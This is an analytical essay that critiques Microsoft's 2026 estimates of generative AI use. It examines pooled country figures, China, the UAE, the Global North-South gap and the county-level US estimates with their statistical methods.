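Microsoft therefore has 117 different measurements for 147 economies. The 36 pooled economies have roughly 1.1 billion inhabitants, and 29 of them are in sub-Saharan Africa, where only 12 economies have their own estimates. The technical paper marks the pooled rows with a dagger. The May edition doesn't, so a reader who looks up Ghana will find 10.1% with no sign that the figure is for a group of countries. Readers can identify pooled economies by checking whether their figures match in all three periods. Kenya has the same first-quarter figure as the Central African group, 8.7%, but its earlier figures differ because Microsoft measured it separately.

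Nigeria has over 200 million people, so it must have failed the traffic test, which is strange because Lesotho and Gambia, with between 2 and 3 million each, passed. Misra and colleagues don't say how much traffic they required or how close Nigeria came. Because they pool the data and Nigeria has more than half of its group's population, the group's 10.1% may well be close to Nigeria's own level. The figure is much less informative about Niger, where GDP per person is $643, compared with $1,597 in Nigeria and $2,260 in Ghana. In the South American group, Guyana's GDP per person is $20,765, almost four times Suriname's.

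Pooled figures become misleading when combined with national data. The paper's appendix lists AI use among internet users, which is the AI user share divided by the share of people online. For Uganda, the calculation divides the East African average of 6.4% by the country's own very low rate of internet access. The result is 66%, the highest value in the list, above the United Arab Emirates and Singapore, but it doesn't measure Ugandans' enthusiasm for AI. The same calculation gives 48% for Burkina Faso and 13% for Ghana, although both start from the same pooled figure of 8.7%. Misra and colleagues sensibly left pooled economies out of their own analysis of internet users, but the numbers are still in the appendix, where others could copy them.

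Pooling also hides changes within a group. The table shows the same 0.8-point gain for all twelve West African economies in the first quarter of 2026, and would do so even if use surged in Ghana and stagnated in Mali.

A country's separate estimate can still be inaccurate. Microsoft puts Kenya's usage at 8.7%, but *Kenya Records World's Highest AI Usage at 97.5%* (Whitehead, 2026), an article on the news site iAfrica, reported a survey in which 97.5% of Kenya's online adults said they had used at least one AI tool in the past month. Part of the difference arises because the survey covers only people who are online, while Microsoft's estimate covers all working-age people. About 36% of Kenyans are online, based on Misra and colleagues' numbers, so even if the survey were exactly right, only about 35% of the population would be users, assuming that working-age people go online at the same rate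 as everyone else. That is still four times Microsoft's estimate. The survey probably attracted the keenest internet users, which would make its figure too high. Microsoft doesn't observe AI use on phones, which is how Kenyans mostly go online, and this could make its estimate too low. The true share is probably somewhere between the two, but neither source narrows it down much.

### China's missing growth

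Microsoft's figures for China are hard to believe. They put the share at 16.4% in the first quarter of 2026, only 0.1 points higher than in the second half of 2025. That was the smallest gain of any economy; the next smallest was 0.4 points. India, whose GDP per person is a fifth of China's, overtook it. The May edition has a section on a "growth wave" in Asia but doesn't mention that the share in China, Asia's largest economy, had barely grown.

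The technical paper also gives two different figures for China in 2025. Its country table lists 15.4%, but in discussing DeepSeek's release in January 2025, Misra and colleagues write that China's share rose from 8% to 20%, or over 195 million people, and that the growth appeared to be sustained.

The two figures can both be right, because the 20% is a three-month average from the end of the period, while the country table probably also covers months before DeepSeek's release. If the share had been 8% for three months and 20% for the next five, the average would be 15.5%, almost exactly the figure in the table.

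That solution makes the later figures harder to explain. If China was at 20% in mid-2025 and at 16.3% in the second half, its share fell by almost a fifth, even though Microsoft's table shows a rise of 0.9 points. A fall is quite possible in these data, because anyone who switched from DeepSeek to Doubao would drop out of the count. Microsoft may also have changed its calculation or averaged the later figures over longer periods. In any of these cases, the series from 15.4% to 16.4% is a poor guide to how many people in China use AI. China's official survey counts far more users.

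China's size makes this a problem for the world figure too. The 195 million users at 20% imply a working-age population of about 975 million, or 18% of the world's. For every five points that Microsoft underestimates China's share, its world figure is about 0.9 points too low. If the true Chinese share in early 2026 were 30%, the world share would be 20.3% instead of 17.8%. The flat Chinese figure also lowers the reported growth in the world share. Outside China, the share rose from 16.3% to about 18.1%, a gain of 1.8 points, compared with the 1.5 reported for the world.

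### Russia and Iran among the fastest growers

Our World in Data, which republishes the estimates, repeats Misra and colleagues' warning that data from Russia and Iran are limited. Microsoft's May edition omits the warning and lists both countries among the 15 economies where AI use has grown fastest since the first half of 2025. Iran is fifth, at 31.4%, and Russia is fifteenth, at 24.6%.

The list ranks economies by relative growth, which favours those that start low. Russia's share rose by 1.9 percentage points, from 7.6% to 9.5%. The United Arab Emirates gained 10.7 points over the same period but didn't make the list, because its share grew by only 18% relative to its starting level.

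The starting levels for Russia and Iran also look too low. Mexico and Russia have almost the same GDP per person, but in the first half of 2025 Mexico's share was 16.7%, more than twice Russia's, even though a larger proportion of Russians are online. Iran and Jordan are even closer in GDP per person, at $4,466 and $4,456, but Jordan's share was 25.4% and Iran's was 9.6%. Some of the difference may be real, since the main American chatbots aren't officially available in Russia or Iran. But Microsoft may count people who reach them through a VPN as users in another country, which would make the figures for Russia and Iran too low.

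Underestimating the level of use wouldn't distort relative growth if Microsoft missed the same proportion of users in every period. With limited data, that is harder to count on. The people who still send diagnostic data from Russia may be an unusual group, and its makeup can change as companies replace or reconfigure their computers. Russia's share rose by 0.4 points in the second half of 2025 and by 1.5 points in the following period. Growth may really have accelerated, perhaps through the Russian assistants on Microsoft's list, or the group being observed may have changed. Microsoft offers no evidence for either explanation.

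AI use probably did grow in Russia and Iran, as it did almost everywhere. But their places on the list deserve little weight, especially since Russia barely made it, with growth 0.2 percentage points below Cambodia's.

### Seventy per cent in the United Arab Emirates

The United Arab Emirates' share in the second quarter was 73.3%, as RYT9 reported, not the 70.1% given by IT之家. Al Bayan also gives 73.3%, and its figures for Singapore, South Korea and the United States match IT之家's. *UAE pulls ahead in global ranking on AI adoption* (Jassem, 2026), published in the Abu Dhabi newspaper The National, supports the higher figure because it reported that the country was pulling further ahead of both Singapore and the global average. The lead over Singapore was 6.7 points in the first quarter, and a share of 73.3% puts it at 9.0. A share of 70.1% would have cut that lead to 5.8 points and also narrowed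 the lead over the global average.

It is harder to explain how 70.1% of working-age people in the UAE could be using AI in a given period. In January, Microsoft credited the leading countries' success to policy, particularly early investment in infrastructure, skills and government adoption. *Microsoft AI Diffusion Report highlights the UAE's continued progress in AI adoption*, a press release published by Zawya, gives much the same explanation for the UAE's figure. It also says AI has become "increasingly embedded" in how people work and learn, but the estimate can't show this because it counts people who visited only once.

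The United Arab Emirates has some clear advantages in adopting AI. Virtually everyone is online, according to the internet figures that Misra and colleagues use. About nine in ten residents are foreigners, most of whom came to work, so young and middle-aged adults make up an unusually large share of the population. Dubai is a centre for trade and finance, with many of the office jobs in which people use chatbots. English, the language that most AI systems handle best, is the usual language of business.

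Qatar has most of these advantages and a much higher GDP per person than the UAE, yet its share was 41.8% in the first quarter of 2026. Kuwait, another rich Gulf state with a largely foreign workforce, was at 21.1%. So neither wealth nor demography explains much of the Emirati lead. Policy might explain more, because the Emirati government has promoted AI more heavily and for longer than most, but nobody appears to have tested that explanation against these figures.

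The method could contribute as well. A share of 70.1% doesn't require 70% of the country's Windows users to use AI. If the Emirates get the full device factor, the share of desktop users needed depends on the ratio of mobile to desktop traffic:

| Mobile traffic relative to desktop | Desktop AI share needed for an estimate of 70.1% | Estimate if desktop and phone users overlapped completely |
|---|---|---|
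| 1.0 | 45% | 45% |
| 1.5 | 36% | 54% |
| 2.0 | 29% | 58% |

With a ratio of 2, Microsoft would need to observe AI use among only 29% of Windows users, and the rest of the estimate would come from assumptions about phones. The last column shows the result if everyone who used AI on the less common device also used it on the more common one. Other countries' estimates would also fall under that assumption, so the Emirates might well stay in first place, but with perhaps half the working-age population using AI.

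Unequal access to devices may cause a second error. Much of the Emirati workforce consists of construction workers, drivers, cleaners and domestic workers, many of whom have a phone but no computer. Office workers may have several devices. Microsoft's device factor depends on the average number of devices per person, so it is the same whether everyone has one computer or half the people have two and the rest have none. In the second case, the method would apply the habits of office workers to everyone. In the middle row of the table, 36% of Windows users use AI. If only half the population had a computer, the true desktop share would be 18%, and the same formula would give an overall estimate of about 40% instead of 70%.

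That example is extreme, since workers without a computer may use AI on their phones more than the formula accounts for. The problem should affect Qatar at least as much, so it can raise the Emirati figure without explaining the gap between the two countries. Differences in phone traffic, or in which employers allow their computers to send data, might explain some of that gap. Misra and colleagues publish the results for each country but not the device ratios, opt-in rates or mobile ratios behind them.

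The growth of the Emirati figure is less remarkable than its level. From the first half of 2025 to the first quarter of 2026 it rose by 18%, the same as the world share. In the second quarter it rose by 4.6%, more slowly than the world's 5.6%, though its lead in percentage points still grew. Whatever makes the Emirati figure exceptional, whether policy, office work or how the estimate accounts for phones and computers, already affected the first one Microsoft published. It is fairly safe to conclude that the country has one of the world's highest rates of AI use, but much less certain that seven in ten of its working-age residents use AI. The obvious way to check is a survey that reaches labourers as well as office workers.

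## Whether the gap between Global North and Global South is widening

Microsoft has described a widening gap between the Global North and the Global South in each 2026 edition of its report. It wrote in January that AI use had grown "nearly twice as fast" in the North, and in May that it had grown "more than twice as fast". The second-quarter figures, which RYT9 and Al Bayan both give, bring the number of readings to four.

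| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in percentage points | North's share divided by South's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

The gap in percentage points has grown every time. The ratio between the two shares has hardly moved.

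The phrase "more than twice as fast" compares percentage-point gains in the North and South. In the first quarter of 2026, the North gained 2.8 points, 2.2 times the South's 1.3. Relative to its starting level, the North's share grew by 11.3% and the South's by 9.2%, so the phrase is misleading if read as a comparison of growth rates.

The difference between percentage-point gains and relative growth is larger for individual economies. The United States rose from 28.3% to 31.3%, while the pooled estimate for eight East African economies rose from 6.8% to 7.6%. The United States gained almost four times as many percentage points but grew more slowly in relative terms, by 10.6% compared with about 12% in East Africa.

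### Allowing for the shape of adoption

Neither percentage-point gains nor relative growth is ideal for comparing groups at different stages of adoption. New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve. Growth is slow while few people have heard of the product, fastest when about half of its eventual users have it, and slow again once most of them do. On the lower half of that curve, a group at 25% gains more points a month than a group at 14%, even if the second group is following the same path a few years later. Relative growth is highest at the beginning and falls as the share rises, so it makes groups that started later appear to be growing faster.

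Log-odds avoid both problems if the curve has the standard logistic form. The odds are the number of users for each non-user, so a share of 27.5% gives odds of 27.5 to 72.5, or 0.38. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

If the share of people who use AI, p, follows a logistic curve that ends at 100%, its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), rise by the same amount every month. Two groups on the same curve therefore have equal growth in log-odds, even if one is further along.

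In the first quarter of 2026, the log-odds of generative AI use rose by 0.145 in the Global North, from −1.115 to −0.969, and by 0.103 in the Global South, from −1.807 to −1.704. By this measure, use grew about 1.4 times as fast in the North.

| Growth since the previous reading (North / South) | Second half of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 1.8 / 1.0 | 2.8 / 1.3 | 1.3 / 0.8 |
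| Relative growth | 7.9% / 7.6% | 11.3% / 9.2% | 4.7% / 5.2% |
| Log-odds | 0.099 / 0.085 | 0.145 / 0.103 | 0.064 / 0.060 |
| North's pace as a multiple of the South's, in points | 1.8 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| The same, in relative growth | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| The same, in log-odds | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.1 |

It is unclear which months each reading covers, but this doesn't affect these comparisons because the dates are the same for both groups. By the second quarter, AI use in the Global North was no longer growing twice as fast as in the Global South on any measure, although the gap still widened by 0.5 percentage points.

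Because the published figures are rounded, a gain of 1.3 points could be anything from 1.2 to 1.4. The North's gain was therefore between 1.9 and 2.4 times the South's in the first quarter, and between 1.3 and 2.0 times in the second. Microsoft has the unrounded figures and presumably checked that the first-quarter multiple was above two, but nobody can confirm this from the published table. Rounding could also account for the South's apparent lead in relative growth in the second quarter, since the North's rate was between 4.4% and 5.1% and the South's between 4.5% and 5.9%. The North clearly grew faster in relative terms only in the first quarter of 2026.

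### Where the new users live

The published averages reveal how large the two groups are. If w is the North's part of the world's working-age population, then

w × 27.5% + (1 − w) × 15.4% = 17.8%

which gives w = 2.4/12.1, or 19.8%. The other three readings give between 20% and 21%. So about a fifth of working-age people, or roughly 1.06 billion, live in the North, and about 4.24 billion live in the South.

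A small gain in the South therefore means many new users. In the first quarter of 2026 the North added about 30 million users and the South about 55 million, roughly two-thirds of the total. In the second quarter the South's share of new users was about 70%. By then the South had some 690 million of the world's almost 1 billion users, even though people in the North were much more likely to use AI.

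The country table in the May edition doesn't show which economies belong to the North and which to the South. RYT9 gives the United States, South Korea, Japan, Israel and New Zealand as examples of the North. The North must include more than rich economies, although The Star calls the two groups "developed countries" and "the developing world". The United States, Canada, the European Union, Britain, Norway, Switzerland, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand have only about 730 million people of working age between them. Weighting Microsoft's estimates by rough population figures gives these economies an average of about 33%, well above the published 27.5% for the North. The North must also contain around 330 million people with an average share of only 14% or 15%. Russia, Turkey, Ukraine and the Central Asian countries are the obvious candidates. If they are in the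 group, the gap between rich economies and the South is closer to 18 percentage points than to 12.

China and India must both be in the South. Each has about 18% of the world's working-age people, so if either were in the North, it would make up almost all of the North's working-age population, leaving too little for the United States, Europe and Japan.

China's membership matters because Microsoft's figure for it rose by only 0.1 points in the first quarter of 2026, and that figure is unreliable. China makes up about 23% of the South. If x is the gain in the rest of the group, then

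0.23 × 0.1 + 0.77 × x = 1.3

and x is about 1.7 points. The table shows the effect on the comparison with the North.

| First quarter of 2026 | Whole South | South without China |
|---|---|---|
| Share at the start | 14.1% | 13.4% |
| Share at the end | 15.4% | 15.1% |
| Gain in points | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Relative growth | 9.2% | 12.3% |
| North's gain in points as a multiple of the South's | 2.2 | 1.7 |
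| Gap to the North at the end, in points | 12.1 | 12.4 |

Without China, the North's multiple stays below two regardless of rounding, and the South's relative growth is slightly higher than the North's 11.3%. Measured in log-odds, growth in the two regions is nearly equal.

China had little effect in the previous period, because its gain of 0.9 points was close to the average for the South. Without China, the North's multiple was also about 1.7 in that period. So the change from "nearly twice" in January to "more than twice" in May happened only because China's estimate stopped growing. The gap still widens without China, from about 11.3 to 12.4 points.

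Microsoft's estimate has a second weakness in the rest of the South. It tracks growth on computers, so it probably misses many new users in places where most people go online by phone. OpenAI's finding that ChatGPT has grown faster in poorer countries is some evidence for this concern.

### Whether points or ratios matter

Microsoft argues for using percentage points on the basis of who benefits from AI. In January it wrote that AI's benefits were expanding but "not expanding equally", and noted that the ten economies with the largest gains in points were all high-income. Its November AI Diffusion Report warned that the gap would "define who benefits from AI for decades to come" without a focused effort to close it.

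There is a good case for measuring the gap in percentage points. If each user gains about the same from AI, the difference in average benefit between two groups depends on the percentage-point difference in their shares of users. Fast percentage growth from a low base doesn't help the people in a country who still don't use AI. In the first half of 2025, about 415 million more people in the Global South would have had to use AI for its share to match the North's. A year later, the number was about 535 million.

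The case for relative measures is that a gap in percentage points opens between early and late adopters of almost any technology, even one that eventually reaches everyone. Suppose both groups follow the same logistic curve, with the log-odds of use rising by 0.3 a year, about the North's recent pace. The South would stay about two and a half years behind throughout, but the gap would widen from 12.6 points to about 18 over the next four years before starting to close. At its widest, the North would be at 59% and the South at 41%.

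Microsoft measures growth differently in its regional comparison and in its list of the 15 fastest-growing economies on the next page. The list uses relative growth, and 13 of the 15 economies have a GDP per person below $14,000. By that measure, growth was 11% in the North and 9% in the South, a much less dramatic contrast than the one Microsoft reported.

The gap in AI use between the Global North and Global South has widened in percentage points, which are the right measure of how unequal use is today. They are a poor guide to whether the South is falling further behind on the same adoption path, and the evidence that it is comes mainly from one quarter and depends heavily on China.

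The example of two groups on one curve assumes that everyone in both groups can eventually use AI. If a third of the South stays offline, its curve will level off much lower and part of the gap will be permanent, which would strengthen Microsoft's case. The outlook therefore depends on how much of the gap comes from unequal access.

### How much access explains

Microsoft attributes the gap to limited access to "reliable electricity, internet connectivity, and digital skills" in the Global South. Al Bayan and RYT9 report that the second-quarter edition gives the same explanation. In May, Microsoft supported it with a funnel chart that starts with the whole population and narrows at each stage.

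| Stage | Global North | Global South |
|---|---|---|
| Has electricity | 98.1% | 88.9% |
| Uses the internet | 90.1% | 65.7% |
| Has basic digital skills | 70.1% | 48.2% |
| Uses generative AI | 27.5% | 15.4% |

Among internet users, 30.5% use AI in the North (27.5/90.1) and 23.4% in the South (15.4/65.7). By this measure, the North's share is 1.3 times the South's, compared with 1.8 times among all working-age people, and the gap is 7.1 percentage points instead of 12.1.

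Internet access thus accounts for about half of the gap. If 90.1% of people in the South were online, and 23.4% of them used AI, as is true of those online now, the South's share of AI users would be 21.1%. That would close 5.7 of the 12.1 points. Even if everyone in the South were online, the share would reach only 23.4% at that rate. More of the South's working-age people are online but don't use AI (50.3%) than are offline (34.3%).

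Electricity explains much less of the gap. Most of the difference remains among people with electricity, of whom about 28% use AI in the North and 17% in the South. Microsoft writes of "reliable" electricity, but the figures it uses measure only whether people have a supply at all, and frequent power cuts could matter more.

Digital skills may explain the gap, but their effect is harder to judge because it is unclear whether Microsoft's percentages refer to the whole population or to internet users. The funnel shows basic skills as a share of the population, 70.1% in the North and 48.2% in the South, which would put AI use among people with those skills at 39% and 32%. But the source that Microsoft cites, from the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, describes internet users with such skills. If the percentages refer to internet users, only 63% of people in the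 North and 32% in the South have the skills. AI use among them would then be about 44% in the North and 49% in the South, and skills would more than explain the gap.

Unequal internet access also explains the gap's size better than its recent growth. Access changes slowly, and it can't have worsened enough in the South within a few months to cause the widening. Unequal access does make the gap in points grow whenever AI use rises everywhere. If the share of internet users who use AI rose from 20% to 30% in both North and South, the gap would grow from 4.9 to 7.3 points with no change in access. The ratio between the two would stay the same, as it roughly has. But the gap has also grown among internet users. With access held at Microsoft's figures, that gap went from 5.5 points in the first half of 2025 to 7.1 in the first quarter of 2026 and 7.3 in the second. If access in the South improved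 over that time, AI use among its internet users grew even less than this calculation implies.

Some countries have widespread internet access but low estimated AI use. In the paper by Misra and colleagues, about 91% of people in Thailand and Morocco and 89% in Uzbekistan were online, close to the average for the Global North. Only 10% of internet users in Thailand, 12% in Morocco and 6% in Uzbekistan used AI in the first half of 2025. In Vietnam, which is poorer than Thailand and slightly less connected, the figure was 25%. Price, language, schooling, the kinds of jobs people have or errors in the estimate could all contribute to such differences, which internet access can't explain.

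Comparisons between access and Microsoft's estimate are partly circular, for the same reason as the correlation with income. A country with few computers gets a low estimate even if many people without one use AI on their phones.

### The claim of unmet demand

Misra and colleagues argue that the main barrier in poorly connected countries is access, "not a lack of demand among those already online". Their evidence comes from the 15 economies with the lowest internet use among the 111 that have their own estimates. In these 15 economies, 9% of working-age people used AI, compared with 17% in the broader group. Among internet users, however, the 15 economies averaged 23% and the others 20%. In Zambia, 12% of the whole population and 34% of internet users used AI, and in Pakistan the figures were 10% and 33%.

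The three-point lead of the 15 least connected economies doesn't hold up well. Misra and colleagues don't state how they averaged the economies, but their numbers fit an average weighted by population. With that weighting, Pakistan makes up about a third of the group, and without it the group's average drops to about 18%. The lead also disappears if every economy gets equal weight, since the figures in the paper's appendix then average about 21% for the 15 economies and 23% for the rest. The appendix also differs in places from the main text. For example, the main text lists Guatemala among the countries where more than one in four internet users has taken up AI, but the appendix table gives 23.8%.

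The comparison group's average is also low. It is weighted by population, so China and India dominate it, and in both countries 20% or less of internet users used AI. Matching that average does not mean matching the North, where about 25% of internet users used AI at the time.

Three features of the calculation can also inflate the figures for poorly connected countries. One is that it divides by the share of people online, which magnifies errors when that share is small. Each percentage point of error in the AI user share becomes 3.3 points in the share among people online if 30% of the population is online, but 1.1 points if 90% is. If Microsoft overestimated Pakistan's AI user share by three points, the true share among people online would be 23% instead of 33%. Correcting the same error in France would lower its figure only from 45% to 42%.

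The device factor makes such an overestimate likely in the poorest countries, because it never falls below 0.1, however few computers a country has. In the earlier example of the country with the fewest computers, this floor raised the estimated AI user share from 2.0% to 9.8%. If 30% of that country's people were online, the floor would raise the connected share from 7% to 33%, about the same as Zambia's. Misra and colleagues don't publish the device ratios, so it isn't possible to calculate how much of Zambia's figure comes from the floor.

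Age adds another upward bias, because the AI user share covers people aged 15 to 64 while the internet figures cover the whole population, including young children. Suppose 60% of a country's people are of working age, and 45% of them are online but only 20% of everyone else is. Internet use in the whole population is then 35%. An AI user share of 10% would give a connected share of 29%, although the correct figure for working-age people is 22%. Poor countries tend to have many children, so the bias is probably largest there, and the South's 23.4% is likely to be somewhat too high relative to the North's 30.5%.

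Even an accurate figure for AI use among internet users wouldn't show how many people would use AI if more came online. Where only three in ten people use the internet, those users tend to be younger, richer, better educated and more urban than people who are offline, all of which makes them likelier to try a chatbot. Misra and colleagues accept that later arrivals may have weaker digital skills or poorer connections and may take up AI more slowly. Their figures for today's internet users are therefore probably closer to an upper limit than to a forecast for people who are still offline. They sensibly recommend cheaper internet access and digital skills training alongside new infrastructure.

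## How use varies within the United States

Three weeks after its global report, Microsoft published estimates of AI use for every American state and more than 3,100 counties. They cover the first quarter of 2026, when the national share was 31.3%. Misra and colleagues describe the method in a technical report (MSR-TR-2026-18) and say they know of no other public dataset of consistent county-level estimates.

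The county estimates start from the same measure as the national figure, the share of regular Microsoft users who visit an AI service. Misra and colleagues assign users to counties by internet address. The result for a single county can be badly wrong because small counties have few users, an internet address may point to the wrong side of a county line, and tourists are counted along with residents. Misra and colleagues judged the raw county figures too noisy to use directly, so they fitted a statistical model to them.

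### Borrowing information for thin counties

The model describes each county's rate of AI use as a sum on the log-odds scale:

log-odds(μ) = α + xβ + s + u + ε

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| μ | The county's underlying rate of AI use |
| α | A national baseline (unrelated to the opt-in rate in the national method) |
| x | The shares of residents over 65, under 17 and aged 18 to 24, and whether the county is metropolitan, micropolitan (small-town) or rural |
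| β | How strongly each item in x goes with AI use |
| s | An effect common to all counties in the state |
| u | An effect that tends to be similar in neighbouring counties, including those that touch only at a corner |
| ε | Whatever is left over |

Suppose the baseline is −1.4, which corresponds to a rate of about 20%. If a young population adds 0.5, the state adds 0.1 and the neighbours subtract 0.2, the total is −1.0, or about 27%.

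A second formula connects this underlying rate to y, the share that Microsoft actually observes:

y ~ Beta(μκ, (1 − μ)κ)

The observed rate y varies randomly around the true rate μ, following a beta distribution, which keeps it between 0 and 1. The number κ sets how close y stays to μ, and it is larger in counties with more users. Suppose age, county type, state and neighbours all suggest a rate of 20%, but Microsoft observes 30%. If κ is 50, the observed rate typically differs from the true rate by 5.6 points, so a 10-point difference is not unusual and the estimate stays fairly close to 20%. If κ is 10,000, the typical difference is 0.4 points, so a true rate of 20% is practically impossible and the estimate moves almost all the way to 30%.

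The county estimates come from a Bayesian method, which combines the data with prior assumptions, such as the similarity of neighbouring counties. The estimate for Maricopa County in Arizona, which contains Phoenix, is based largely on the county's own data, while the estimate for Harding County in New Mexico (635 inhabitants) is based almost entirely on its neighbours, age mix and rural character. The method also gives a range of uncertainty for every county.

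### Replacement, scaling and calibration

Misra and colleagues then make three adjustments. First, they replace the model's result for 268 of the 3,143 counties (8.5%) with a simpler estimate based on age mix and state. They do this where, for example, internet addresses are unreliable or Microsoft sees suspiciously many users for the number of residents. Most of these counties are small, with a median working-age population of about 12,000.

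Microsoft then scales each county's estimate for access to computers, smartphones and the internet. It uses the ratio of smartphone to computer ownership from a Census Bureau survey, whereas the national method uses web traffic. It also adjusts for its own data on broadband use and for Census data on computers and internet access. These measures overlap, and the report gives no formula for combining them, so the method could lower the estimates for poorly connected counties twice for the same lack of access.

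Finally, they multiply all county shares by a single number, chosen so that the average, weighted by working-age population, equals the national estimate. The counties therefore average 31.3% and can't be used to check the national estimate. If the true national share were 25%, the published metropolitan share of 32.9% would fall to 26.3% and the rural share of 16.2% to 12.9%. Metropolitan counties would still have twice the rural share, but the gap would shrink from 16.7 to 13.3 percentage points.

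Calibration might also explain some small discrepancies between press reports. *America's new AI map shows something surprising* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives 36.5% for Maryland and 73.7% for Williamsburg, Virginia, while *Report shows steady, yet uneven, AI adoption across US* (Route Fifty, 2026) gives 36.3% and 73.2%. Most of Lichtenberg's figures are higher by roughly the same proportion, a little over half a per cent. This would happen if they came from a draft that used a slightly different multiplier.

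### Tests of the model

No independent count of AI users by county exists, so Misra and colleagues could test only whether the model reproduces its own estimates when they withhold data. They refitted it 51 times, each time leaving out one state or the District of Columbia and predicting its counties from age mix and county type alone. Across 1,602 counties with more than 10,000 regular users each, the predictions had a correlation of 0.88 with the full model's estimates and differed from them by 2.0 points on average.

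That is a good result, and the test isn't circular, because the full model's estimates for such large counties mostly follow observed data. But both sets of figures were scaled in the same way for devices and internet access, which would make them somewhat similar even if the underlying predictions were poor. The test also leaves out the other half of the counties, where the model depends most on its predictors.

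The evidence that using data from neighbouring counties improves the estimates is weaker. In each of the five most populous states, Misra and colleagues withheld blocks of adjoining counties, about a fifth of the total, and predicted them with and without the neighbour effect. Including the effect reduced the error by 10% to 18% in California, Florida and Pennsylvania. In Texas and New York, the model did as well or slightly better without it. They didn't run this test in the sparsely populated states of the Great Plains, where many counties have little data of their own.

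### The urban-rural gap

The AI user share was 32.9% in metropolitan counties, 21.8% in micropolitan ones and 16.2% in rural ones. (Microsoft gives 21.7% for the middle group in its announcement.)

"Rural" here covers only counties with fewer than 5,000 people living in towns, which together have one or two per cent of the population. Most Americans outside metropolitan areas live in the micropolitan group. About 86% of the population is metropolitan, so use among the remaining 14% must average roughly 21.5% for the national rate to be 31.3%. The gap between metropolitan areas and the rest of the country is therefore about 11 points, rather than the 16.7 that Microsoft emphasises.

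Microsoft also says uneven adoption partly explains why the United States ranks only 21st in the world, but it can't explain much of it. If every county matched the metropolitan average, the national share would rise by just 1.6 points, to 32.9%. The country gained slightly more than that in the second quarter alone, and its rank didn't change.

The metropolitan figure comes mostly from direct data, since large counties dominate the weighted average. Rural counties tend to have the fewest users, so their estimates depend more on the model's assumption that rural counties resemble one another. The assumption has some basis in data, because Microsoft estimates the size of the rural effect from the use it does observe in rural counties. But the hundreds of counties with little data and estimates near 16% don't each provide independent evidence of the gap. The adjustment for internet access probably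 also widens the gap, and Misra and colleagues don't report its size before the adjustment.

Lavista Ferres told Lichtenberg that "you still have a big gap" after controlling for factors such as age and income. The technical report doesn't include that analysis. A regression on the finished county estimates would be a poor test, because county type was an input to them. A regression on the observed shares, limited to counties with many users, would be more convincing.

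Trust may contribute to the difference between urban and rural use. According to Axios' *AI adoption splits along urban-rural lines* (2026), more than half of urban respondents in a survey expected AI to act in the public interest, compared with less than 40% of rural ones. Lavista Ferres also mentioned trust to Route Fifty, but said Microsoft was "only seeing correlation" so far. Brad Smith partly blamed the industry's products, which he told Axios need to be more useful and easier to use.

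### College towns

Nearly all the highest estimates are for places with a large university. Among counties with at least 10,000 working-age people, all of the top 15 have a college, and 13 are in the top 5% of counties for their share of residents aged 18 to 24. Joslyn (2026), in *Insight Kansas*, and Axios' *Higher-ed counties lead Arkansas in AI usage* (2026) report the same pattern within individual states.

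| County or city | University | AI user share |
|---|---|---|
| Williamsburg, Virginia | William & Mary | 73.2% |
| Harrisonburg, Virginia | James Madison University | 67.5% |
| Madison County, Idaho | Brigham Young University–Idaho | 67.2% |
| Brazos County, Texas | Texas A&M University | 64.5% |
| Story County, Iowa | Iowa State University | 64.2% |
| Douglas County, Kansas | University of Kansas | 57.2% |
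| Washington County, Arkansas | University of Arkansas | 45.2% |

The figures for Brazos and Story are Lichtenberg's and may be a few tenths of a point too high.

Lavista Ferres remarked that Williamsburg would rank first in the world if it were a country. The comparison deserves some scepticism. Williamsburg is a small city that attracts many tourists, and 36.2% of its residents are between 18 and 24. If about 70% of residents are of working age, then even if every 18-to-24-year-old uses AI, about 45% of the other working-age residents must also use it, which is far above the national average. University staff might well use AI at that rate. But Williamsburg is also the size of a typical county among the 268 whose results Misra and colleagues replaced. The report doesn't list those counties, so it is unclear whether the 73.2% reflects observed use or mainly a prediction from the number of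 young people.

This matters less for the overall pattern. Brazos and Douglas each have more than 100,000 people, so the model should follow their own data closely. *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026) provides some independent support from the card payments of 174 million American consumers. Only 2.9% paid for a major AI service in April 2026, but the share was highest among younger and richer people. Household surveys also find more use among young adults.

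Microsoft reports average use of 28.6% in counties with a higher proportion of 18-to-24-year-olds and 20.3% in the others. Lichtenberg puts the dividing line at 10% of the population. Both averages are below the national figure of 31.3%. The two groups together make up the whole country, so this would be impossible if the averages were weighted by population. They must be simple averages, in which a county of 1,000 people counts as much as Los Angeles. Because they describe typical counties rather than typical Americans, they can't be compared with the 32.9% for metropolitan areas.

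Lavista Ferres told Route Fifty that Microsoft planned to repeat the study after three months, partly to see how far AI use in university towns drops when students leave for the summer. Microsoft doesn't appear to have published new county figures since. The 33.0% that IT之家 reported for the second quarter is for the whole United States.

### States and large metropolitan areas

Maryland leads the states at 36.3%, followed by Utah (35.7%), Texas (35.3%), Virginia (34.7%) and New Jersey (34.5%). The District of Columbia is higher, at about 40.6%, and West Virginia is last at about 20.8%. California is at 34.1%, and New York is 14th at 32.9%, 3.4 points behind Maryland. Differences this small are a weak basis for explaining why one state is ahead of another.

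Among the 35 largest metropolitan areas, the shares range from almost 40% in Washington to just over 25% in Pittsburgh. Misra and colleagues attribute Washington's lead to its federal, legal and consulting jobs. Commuting might also raise the share for the District itself, which has far more jobs than working residents. Someone who lives in Virginia and works on a laptop in a Washington office could count towards either place, and Misra and colleagues don't explain how they handle such cases.

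Having many rural counties doesn't fully explain a state's low rank. Minnesota is 38th, and Axios (2026) reports shares of 28.4% in the state's metropolitan counties and 13.1% in its rural ones, both below the national averages for those types of county. Minnesota is also fairly rich and well educated, so its rank is harder to explain. Arkansas is 40th even though its leading county is far above the national average.

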